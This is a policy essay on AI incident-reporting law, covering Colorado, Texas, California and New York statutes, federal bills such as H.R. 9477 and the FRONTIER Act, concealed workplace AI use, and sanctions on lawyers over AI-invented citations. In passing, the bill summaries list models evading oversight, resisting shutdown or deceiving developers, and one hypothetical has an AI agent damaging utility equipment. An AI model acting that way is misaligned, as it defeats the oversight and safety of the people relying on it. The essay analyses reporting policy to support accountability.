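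The 2024 law dealt better with the incentive not to look for problems. Deployers had to assess each system's impact every year and check that it wasn't discriminating, so a company that skipped these checks to avoid finding discrimination would have broken the law. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the checks if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Exempt deployers still had to report any discrimination they discovered, though they didn't have to look for it.

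A deployer's report could also have reached other deployers through the developer. According to a summary by the New Mexico Legislature, a developer that received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the other deployers it knew of. This was probably the most useful reporting rule in the law, but it depended on the first deployer choosing to tell the developer, since that deployer was only required to notify the attorney general.

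No one ever had to comply with the original Colorado AI Act. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, and in April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the attorney general and xAI then jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. So there is no evidence on whether deployers would have sent the notices, or whether applicants' lawyers would have used them.

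### What replaced the duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) confirms that the new law doesn't require deployers to notify the attorney general of discrimination. The law also drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments.

Deployers must notify people before using an automated tool that materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them or approve their loan. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe it and explain the tool's role. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, correct wrong personal data, and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

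A 55-year-old whom the Denver company rejects would learn which product and version scored the application. But one rejection doesn't show whether the product marks down older people. The company could find out by comparing hundreds of applicants, and the 2024 law would have required it to do so and then tell the attorney general. Under the new law, discovering the pattern depends on the company choosing to check, or on someone suing and obtaining its records. Deployers must keep for three years the records that show their compliance, which may include the software's version numbers and a log of changes.

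Some employers will still audit for bias. Ogletree Deakins advises them to continue because they remain liable for discrimination and because California's employment rules expressly treat evidence of bias testing as relevant. But an employer can't know beforehand whether an audit will help its defence or create evidence for the other side.

The attorney general must give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix seems possible. This replaces the 2024 defence for deployers that found and cured their own violations, so a company can now wait for the attorney general's letter and then comply, with much the same result as if it had looked for the problem itself. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, only companies that come forward before anyone catches them would receive leniency.

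The new law may even favour companies that don't check for violations, because the attorney general can skip the 60-day period to cure violations for a company that knowingly broke the law. Suppose a compliance officer emails a manager that rejected applicants aren't getting their explanations, and the manager does nothing. The company could lose its chance to cure because of that email, whereas a company that had never checked would keep it. The risk would be much lower if the company acted on the email.

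In a discrimination lawsuit, the court must divide fault between the deployer and the developer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer had intended, documented or marketed it. If the Denver company chose managers with software sold for hiring warehouse staff, an honest incident report would include this, since other employers might be making the same mistake, but disclosing it could free the developer from liability. The company also cannot protect itself by having the developer promise to cover its losses, because the law voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

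Very little of this affects the hospital in the sepsis case. The new law exempts FDA-regulated medical devices and most healthcare organisations, except when those organisations use AI in employment decisions. The hospital would owe its patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

### The defence in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, doesn't require deployers to report incidents either, but it shields a company from liability if the company discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework. As in Colorado, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. The company then has to state in writing that it has fixed the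 problem and supply supporting documents.

This defence resembles Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal to treat firms that investigate themselves more leniently, because it depends on how the company found the violation. It also avoids penalising companies for knowing too much, as Colorado's law does. But the Act mainly forbids intentional misconduct, such as building or using an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully. A company whose hiring software disadvantages older people by accident probably hasn't violated the Act, so it doesn't need the defence. The defence also doesn't protect companies from lawsuits under other laws.

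A Texas company gets the full benefit even if it repairs the fault without telling anyone, but a private repair does not help others who use the same product.

### California and New York put the duty on developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few companies work at that scale. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

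The definition is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

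A serious event can therefore fall below California's threshold. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, seems to be an example. OpenAI disclosed it to the European Union's AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch note, but without a death or injury, most of California's definition doesn't apply. California doesn't require a deployer that suffers losses in such an incident to report it, however serious the incident is, although SB 53 lets members of the public submit reports.

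California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't stop regulators from using a report against the developer, or an injured person from obtaining it through discovery. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but gives frontier developers only 72 hours to report. It too appears to lack a rule that keeps the reports out of lawsuits.

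A voluntary scheme could collect the incidents that these definitions leave out. Federal practices issued in October 2026 take this approach. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would do the same by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, run a voluntary programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities and failures. Deployers could presumably contribute, and common definitions would make their reports easier to combine. But voluntary practices can't create a legal privilege, and the committee's summary of the bill doesn't mention one. A hospital that sent in the nurse's account would rely on whatever legal protection it already had.

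### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Two bills in the House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. The first is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. His office argues in its press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the government has no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with the most advanced models.

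The secretary of commerce would decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. Their developers would have seven days to report a listed event after they knew, or reasonably believed, that it had occurred. The list includes a model trying to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, the theft of a model's weights, and the discovery that a model could substantially help someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Much of the list concerns what a model can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. An ordinary failure, such as a missed case of sepsis, wouldn't count as a listed event.

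A deployer would have no duty under H.R. 9477 unless it modified a model so heavily that it became a developer. But developers may need deployers to tell them about near misses. A developer would have to report a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than its own safeguards prevented the harm, such as luck or a third party. Suppose an AI agent is about to damage a power company's equipment when an engineer happens to disconnect the computer for maintenance. The developer would have to report this, but it may never find out unless the power company tells it. If the developer's own safeguard had stopped the agent, the near-miss rule wouldn't apply, though the agent's behaviour might fall under another item on the list.

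The bill bars anyone from obtaining the developer's report through discovery, admitting it as evidence or otherwise using it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. The same protection covers any material created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting the report. This "sole purpose" test, like the one in the 2022 cybersecurity reporting law, fails to protect any analysis that the developer also wanted for its own engineers.

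The words "against the covered model developer" matter to deployers. Suppose the agent does damage the equipment, and thousands of customers lose power. The developer asks the power company what happened, and the engineer writes, "We gave the agent administrator access because it was quicker." The developer attaches this reply to its report.

If the customers sue the developer, the bill bars them from using the report, and also the engineer's account if the engineer wrote it only for the report. If they sue only the power company, the bar doesn't apply, and they could ask for both the report and the account. If they sue both companies, a court would have to decide whether the account could be used against the power company. The bill thus protects the developer but may not protect the power company, which employs the engineer. Federal law on medical devices protects hospitals better, because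 its bar isn't limited to cases against one party.

H.R. 9477 also bars federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. They may, however, use the information to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. It is unclear how much this exception weakens the ban, because an agency could describe most safety rules as preventing such a risk. The government could also use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself.

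Under another exception, anyone can still be held liable for the underlying incident if an opponent can establish that liability from information obtained independently of the report. The power company's logs and the engineer's testimony would both qualify. The Commerce Department may share reports with law enforcement agencies, and the bill restricts how those agencies use them. But unlike the rule for compelled testimony, the bill doesn't expressly require agencies to prove that their other evidence was independent of the report. An agency could therefore read the report and then gather the same facts elsewhere.

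H.R. 9477 may protect false reports too strongly. It bars the use of a report in a criminal case against the developer and makes no exception for deliberate falsehoods. Prosecutors could not have charged Cruise over its misleading crash report, for example, without using the report itself. The bill's exception for enforcing its own requirements would allow a civil penalty, but it might not allow a prosecution under general criminal law.

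Penalties could reach $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence. In the earlier example, with $1 million in damages and a 1% chance of paying them after staying silent, the concealment penalty had to exceed $39 million. A developer's penalties could pass that figure after 20 days. The protection also lowers q, so the penalty needed would probably be much smaller. Of the American proposals described here, H.R. 9477 comes closest to making disclosure financially worthwhile for developers, though the damages from a catastrophic failure could be thousands of times larger than in the example.

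It would do little to inform deployers. The secretary must notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about certain reports, may share reports with other agencies, and must keep them from the public. The department does not have to warn other power companies that use the same agent.

### The FRONTIER Act

The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), combines incident reporting with licensed outside assessors and emergency powers to suspend a dangerous model. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Commerce Department official. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

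The bill's definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's, but it does not require death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control. A developer would therefore have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Many people would call that a near miss, though the bill has no separate category for near misses.

Members of the public could report critical safety incidents through the same confidential channel, so the power company or its engineer could go directly to the government. This would help when a developer doesn't know about an incident or doesn't want to report it. The official must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public.

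The FRONTIER Act gives incident reports only limited confidentiality. The department must restrict access to staff who need the information, but state attorneys general can also choose to receive the reports. They can sue a developer that breaks the reporting rules for up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill doesn't stop them from using a report in other cases, or stop private plaintiffs from obtaining a report from the developer and using it in court. Its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, covers the outside assessors' work but not incident reports. To withhold those, the department would have to rely on existing exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

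A deployer that used the public channel would take a legal risk. If the power company reported that it had given the agent administrator access, an attorney general could receive the report and use it to investigate the company under state law. The bill would limit states' power to impose new duties on developers, probably including the incident reports that California and New York require. It expressly leaves states free to regulate deployers and users, so Colorado could bring back its duty to report discrimination, and a state could pass a law to protect deployers' reports.

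| | California's SB 53 | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for developers | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No separate category | Yes, if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm | No separate category, but covers loss of control that hurts nobody |
| Can a deployer report? | Yes, as a member of the public | No channel provided | Yes, as a member of the public |
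| Can someone suing the developer use its report? | The law doesn't prevent it | No | The bill doesn't prevent it |
| Can someone suing only the deployer use the developer's report? | The law doesn't prevent it | The bar doesn't cover this | The bill doesn't prevent it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2 million per day | $1 million per violation per day |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House referred H.R. 9477 to its Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and shows no amendments. The FRONTIER Act has broader support, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after its referral to committee on July 23. If the bills haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would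 have to introduce them again.

### Immunity for developers but not for professionals

A third bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, would protect an AI developer from civil lawsuits over errors that its product makes when a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the bill in June 2025.

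To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish the main instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a model card, which describes how the system was tested and where it performs badly. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the system's known failures and update this within 30 days of discovering a new one. The developer stays liable for recklessness, deliberate misconduct and fraud. Professionals get no immunity and would still have to meet their profession's ordinary standard of care.

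Suppose an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor accepts the result, and the patient suffers $2 million in damages. Without the RISE Act, a jury would blame the doctor and the developer equally, and each would end up paying $1 million. With the Act, the outcome would depend on state law. In states where any defendant can owe the full amount, the doctor would owe $2 million and couldn't recover half of it from the developer. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient might not recover the developer's $1 million share, or the jury might assign more of the blame to the doctor.

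If the doctor has a 10% chance of paying damages after staying silent and a 40% chance after reporting, doubling the potential damages raises the concealment penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile from $3 million to $6 million. An insurer would normally pay the damages, so larger damages would give it a stronger reason to discourage the report. The RISE Act does nothing to offset these incentives, because it doesn't make a professional's report privileged or inadmissible.

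Immunity could also improve some reports. A doctor who can't shift part of the damages to the developer has less reason to exaggerate the software's role, though the doctor might still emphasize it to show that trusting the software was reasonable. A developer that can't be sued has less reason to respond to complaints by blaming users. It might also collect reports more willingly, because documenting a new failure would preserve its immunity.

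A report could even help end that immunity. Once a doctor tells the developer about a new kind of misread scan, the developer has 30 days to update its documentation. If it doesn't, patients later injured by the same failure may be able to sue it, and their doctors would no longer face the claims alone. The doctor who reported the failure doesn't benefit, because the developer didn't know about it when that doctor's patient was injured.

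## What stops individual users from reporting AI errors?

An organisation's report of an AI failure usually starts with one person who noticed the problem and may have helped to cause it. That person rarely pays the damages, because in the United States and most of Europe employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work, and their insurance usually covers the employees too. But a nurse or lawyer can still lose a job, a professional licence or the respect of colleagues, which insurance can't replace. Someone who used an AI tool without permission also has to admit that to report its error.

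### Hidden AI use at work

The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% of employees hid their use of AI at work. Other surveys give broadly similar figures. In one by the software company WalkMe, 48.8% of just over 1,000 American workers said they had hidden their AI use to avoid judgement (Fortune, 2025). The share was 53.4% among top executives, so the practice isn't limited to junior staff.

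Concealment may be declining. In WalkMe's 2026 survey of 2,037 American workers, 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). But using forbidden tools still seems common. In a survey by PagerDuty, another software company, 66% of office workers said they had used AI tools they thought their employer didn't permit (TechRadar, *'Intentionally hide using AI'*).

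Companies that sell workplace software paid for most of these surveys, and the questions differ too much to compare the percentages closely. Some workers also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that younger workers worried about being judged or seeming to cut corners, while many older workers saw no need to mention AI.

Unclear rules make reporting riskier. In another WalkMe report, 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for unapproved AI use, but only 21% of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy, and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved (Fortune, 2026). Suppose a paralegal pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account, and the chatbot's summary leaves out a penalty clause. An honest report would reveal the missed clause, the unapproved tool, and a client's confidential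 document on another company's servers. Even if the firm promised not to punish AI mistakes, the paralegal could still get into trouble for using the tool and sharing the document.

### The cost of admitting it

People who hide their AI use are right to expect some disapproval. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed identical code and rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

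In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, and less still if a third party exposed it, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell even when disclosure was compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

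An individual therefore faces much the same choice as an organisation does under the reporting inequality. Suppose a designer would lose 10 points of a client's trust by mentioning AI, and 15 points if the client found out some other way. The designer gains by mentioning it only if the chance of the client finding out is greater than two in three.

The experiments tested only admissions of AI use. Someone who reports an AI error admits both to using AI and to the error, so they could lose more trust, although colleagues might also respect their honesty.

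### Lawyers who had to explain invented citations

Lawyers who file invented citations are probably the best-documented group of users who have had to explain an AI error to an authority. AI systems sometimes make up court cases or attribute false quotations to real ones, and lawyers have copied the results into briefs without checking them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving such errors by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

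In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Hersh first told the judges that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When they asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges searched the free databases she named and couldn't find the quotations. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the court would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

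Two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, blamed typographical mistakes for the errors in their brief and repeatedly denied that AI had caused them. They eventually called it "probable" that their brief writers had used AI without authorisation, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, citing the false citations and their lack of candour. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026) then barred Sethi from the immigration courts for six months as well, which is likely to cost an immigration lawyer far more than the fine.

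Other denials also ended badly. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that Greg Lake, a Nebraska lawyer, denied using AI although 57 of the 63 citations in his brief contained errors. Vaquill AI (2026), citing local television, says that Lake first admitted it in an affidavit two days before the state's chief justice suspended him. In October 2025, a federal court fined Arleesha Wilson $7,500. The court had asked her for four cases that didn't exist, and she sent 1,395 pages of other cases. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she was suspended indefinitely in November 2026, though she had also neglected clients and left large court judgments unpaid.

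Some lawyers who admitted their mistakes were treated much more leniently. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers who had cited invented cases in a suit against Walmart. They had admitted the mistake, withdrawn the filing and paid the other side's costs. The judge fined the lawyer who drafted the filing $3,000 and barred that lawyer from appearing in the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in San Jose imposed no sanction over an allegedly invented citation, because the lawyer had promptly corrected the brief and taken steps to avoid repeating the error (Mealey's, *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026)).

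Admitting an error didn't always help. In the 2025 case *Johnson v. Dunn*, three lawyers admitted and apologised for citations that one of them had taken from ChatGPT. The judge publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, ask whether such harsh sanctions are justified when the substantive harm is typically minimal, and want courts to distinguish honest mistakes from recklessness. In February 2026 a Kansas judge fined a lawyer $5,000 and revoked his admission to the court, even though he had taken responsibility (Law360 (2026), *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*). The fine was twice what Hersh paid after misleading the Fifth Circuit. A court sanctioned a New York lawyer and his firm $10,500, although he admitted that he hadn't verified his citations (Loudon (2026),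 *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*).

### Does candour lower the sanction?

A larger review suggests that promptly admitting an error often helps. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) examined 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were markedly less common after a prompt admission, and more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or made further errors after a warning. But nearly every highly significant original error led to serious consequences.

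Lawyers chose whether to confess or deny, so this difference can't all be due to candour. A lawyer with one wrong citation may find it easier to confess than a lawyer with twenty. Lawyers who deny the error may also have worse records. Hersh had an earlier sanction, and Wilson's suspension rested on five client matters. In a Delaware case, two lawyers paid $3,000 each while a third, who took responsibility, paid nothing, but he had also received the filing at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Either his candour or his smaller part in the mistake could explain why he paid nothing.

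The Fifth Circuit's remark about Hersh is more direct evidence, because the judges who set the sanction said what would probably have changed it. But judges have a reason to publicize leniency for candour, since candour saves them from investigating. Even so, the evidence supports advising a lawyer whose invented citations have been discovered to admit them at once.

Court rulings provide limited evidence about whether to report an AI error that nobody has noticed. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of rulings that discuss AI-generated errors. If a lawyer quietly corrects a brief before anyone complains, or if nobody notices the invented case, there may be no ruling to record. The cases therefore mostly compare honesty with denial after an error is discovered, when the lawyer is already almost certain to be caught. The chance of being caught is much lower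 in most other jobs, where errors are harder to check than a citation, which an opponent can look up in a minute. For example, no one can look up why a nurse closed an alert.

The rulings also give other users little information about the AI. Charlotin's database includes 15 lawyers in entries dated April 23 to May 6, 2026, but identifies the tool for only four, and one of those entries reads "Claude or ChatGPT". A judge mainly needs to know whether the lawyer checked the brief and told the truth, whereas the tool's maker would want the version and the prompt.

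### Overriding the AI, or trusting it

A clinician who reports an AI error may be describing a decision to follow or reject the software's advice. American malpractice law generally judges both decisions by whether the clinician gave the care that a reasonably skilled colleague would have given in the same circumstances. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, but on ordinary principles the results for an injured patient should be roughly as follows.

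| | The AI advised usual care | The AI advised something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinician followed it** | Probably not negligent | May be negligent |
| **The clinician rejected it** | May be negligent | Probably not negligent, even if the AI was right |

Under these rules, clinicians are legally safest when they practise as their colleagues do, whatever the software advises. That could change as colleagues come to rely on AI. In the sepsis case, calling a doctor about a high score was probably usual care, so the nurse who overrode the alert faces the greater legal risk. The RISE Act would protect only the software's developer.

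Jurors may judge an override more harshly than the table suggests. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The 1,334 participants read different versions of the case. According to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 72.9% found the radiologist liable when the AI had caught the brain bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

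When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share blaming the radiologist in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work matters. Some participants heard about a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Participants were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

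Participants in these studies judged written cases, but real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. According to AJMC (2026), the follow-up can't predict real outcomes. Both studies concern radiologists, and neither measured whether clinicians report errors.

If clinicians share the jurors' instincts, though, they will be more willing to report that they relied on the software and it missed a bleed than that they overruled it when it was right, because the first report shifts some of the blame away from them and the second attracts more. A hospital might then receive many reports of AI misses and few of mistaken overrides, and conclude that its staff should trust the software less, even though the unreported overrides are evidence for trusting it more.

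The false-alarm result also suggests how a hospital could make reporting an override less risky for the nurse. The software's log would reveal the override even without a report. The nurse's statement "I overrode the 7 p.m. alert" looks bad alone, but more reasonable beside evidence that most of that week's alerts were false. The hospital has those figures, which the nurse lacks, and could attach them to every override report automatically. Its lawyers might object, because a high false-alarm rate helps the nurse by drawing attention to the hospital's choice of software and threshold.

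### Whistleblower laws and the reporter's own mistake

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report someone else's wrongdoing. In the United States, they typically stop an employer from punishing a worker for reporting a violation of the law or, under some statutes, a danger to the public. They don't excuse the worker's own wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can pay people for reporting securities fraud, including some who took part in it, but it states in its rules that reporting brings no amnesty.

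The nurse's report in the sepsis case contains both kinds of information. "I told my manager in April that I was worried" resembles whistleblowing, especially if ignoring the warning broke a safety rule, while "I should have called the doctor" is a confession. If the hospital dismisses the nurse, the nurse can argue that it did so because of the complaint about the threshold. Under many statutes the hospital can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the nurse for the override even without the complaint, and the nurse's report helps it prove this.

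The 2005 patient-safety law comes closer to protecting people who report their own errors. It forbids a hospital to take adverse employment action against someone for reporting in good faith to a patient safety organisation, or to the hospital so that it can pass the report on. But the ban covers only punishment for reporting, so a hospital that learned of the override from the software's log could say it was disciplining the nurse for the override alone.

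Whistleblower provisions written for AI protect few of the people who work for deployers. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out nurses, paralegals and most other users.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers far more workplaces, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects them from retaliation and from some liability for disclosing confidential information. Ordinary law still governs liability for conduct that wasn't necessary to reveal the breach, so people who report can still be sued or prosecuted for their own earlier mistakes. Many mistakes also fall outside the directive because they break no law. A nurse who misjudges an alert in good faith may have no breach to report, and so no protection as a whistleblower.

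A whistleblower law could leave an AI user safer reporting a colleague's error than their own, although the person who made the error usually knows most about why it happened. Aviation rules fit this problem better because their drafters expected people to report their own mistakes, and pilots must do so to have a penalty waived.

### Consumers

Consumers who use AI for themselves usually have no employer or licence to worry about, and authorities tend to treat them leniently. For example, the same two weeks of Charlotin's database include 25 people who represented themselves in court and filed AI-generated errors. None of them has a monetary penalty listed, whereas seven of the 15 lawyers do. Most of the 25 received a warning, though at least two cases were still open. Elrod, however, cites a Mississippi case in which a man who sued Amazon without a lawyer had to pay costs over invented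 citations.

Many consumers don't report AI errors because they never learn of them. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may not know that software made the decision. Others know that something went wrong but can't tell whether the AI was at fault. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, follows its wrong answer and ends up in hospital. They may still have the conversation, but they probably don't know which version of the model answered or what hidden instructions the company had given it. The provider knows both, and can also check whether other people got the same answer. Without that information, a patient who can't rule out having phrased the question badly may decide that the mistake was theirs.

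Users can also struggle to work out where to send a report. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts voluntary reports from patients about medical devices, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one. In the European Union, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But a chatbot's wrong answer about medicines may not break the Act, and few patients would know whether it did.

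Consumers gain little from reporting an AI error, even when there is an obvious place to report it. A report takes time, may reveal an illness or a private conversation, and mostly benefits strangers. Consumers face no penalties, so offering relief from penalties can't persuade them to report. A button inside the chatbot would make reporting easier and could automatically attach the conversation and the model's version. But the report would go to the provider, which has its own reasons to classify it as a customer complaint and take it no further.

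## Which protections suit AI incident reports, and what would they cost injured people?

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to protect those who report AI incidents. Most of these proposals were designed for developers of advanced models, and few specify what information the protection would keep from an injured person's lawyer. A hospital mainly fears a claim for damages, while a nurse mainly fears losing a job or a licence, so a protection that helps one may do little for the other.

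### What the proposals would protect

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worry that reporting will expose developers to lawsuits, and that having to disclose test results may deter some from testing rigorously. They suggest a safe harbour from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Read narrowly, this only stops people from suing a hospital for sending a report, which is rarely what the hospital fears. Read broadly, it also stops a patient from using the report to prove that the alert threshold was too high. The models they mention from environmental and financial regulation don't settle which reading is right. EPA's audit policy, for example, reduces fines but doesn't restrict lawsuits.

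GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It combines them with heavier duties for developers, who would have to report near misses, including those during training and internal use, and preserve specified data. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. The brief notes that the public learned of several recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had broken into, even though some governments already required reports.

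Other proposals focus on who should have to report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes mandatory reports of certain incidents, voluntary reports of others, and a separate channel for the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, suggests mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from downstream users. This would spare small deployers some paperwork, but in the sepsis case the duty would fall on the provider, which may not know that anyone was hurt.

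The California report also raises the possibility of exempting developers from reporting if they test a product sufficiently before release and publish a summary. But testing before release could not have shown that one hospital would raise its threshold in March.

These groups disagree about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than compulsory ones, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. The forum's members are six large AI developers, which have an interest in keeping those duties narrow. They have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with one another, but hospitals and other deployers aren't members.

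Wei and Heim find agreement among researchers that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since these caused no harm. They cite one estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. But if a hospital's report of a near miss in May is privileged, a patient injured by the same danger in June loses some of the best evidence that the hospital knew about it.

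### What the patient loses

In the earlier example, a hospital's chance of paying $1 million in damages was 10% if it stayed silent, 40% after an ordinary report and 15% after a protected one. If every hospital reports once protected, patients as a group receive more in damages on average only if fewer than one in six hospitals would have reported without protection. If only half of the hospitals that would have stayed silent start reporting, that threshold drops to one in eleven.

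The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why legislators need to know how many operators already report. Car crashes are hard to hide, so a new privilege for crash reports might mostly deprive injured people of evidence they would otherwise have had. Operators may report few hidden failures now, so a privilege for those reports might take away little evidence.

This calculation leaves out the injuries that reports prevent. A warning that saves one patient at another hospital from kidney failure could be worth more than the June patient loses. But the June patient would bear that loss for a stranger's benefit, which is hard to justify unless the law gives the patient something in return.

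One common answer is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, as H.R. 9477, the U.S. House bill on incident reporting, would do. The patient could still use the hospital's logs and the nurse's testimony. But two years later the nurse may not remember why the alert looked false, and the patient may have to pay an expert to reconstruct what was in one paragraph of the report. A lawyer might accept that expense for a claim worth $2 million, but probably not for one worth $5,000 over a wrongly refused loan.

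A hospital could also record damaging facts only in the protected file. The "sole purpose" tests in American laws keep ordinary records available to the patient, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to tell staff not to create them.

Even without a reporting privilege, hospitals can hide their analysis by having lawyers commission it. Wei and Heim add that manufacturers have used broad protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. So patients might not see a frank report even if the law left it unprotected.

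### Careless and dishonest operators

If a hospital would have reported anyway, a privilege lowers the damages it can expect to pay, which could weaken its incentive to be careful. The privilege raises expected damages for a hospital that would otherwise have stayed silent, so the effect on safety again depends on how many hospitals are of each kind.

Legislators can limit the problem by excluding recklessness from the protection, but the line between carelessness and recklessness is uncertain. Because of the nurse's April warning, a poor choice of threshold could count as conscious disregard of a known danger. If so, the hospital would be least sure of its protection when its report contained the most useful information.

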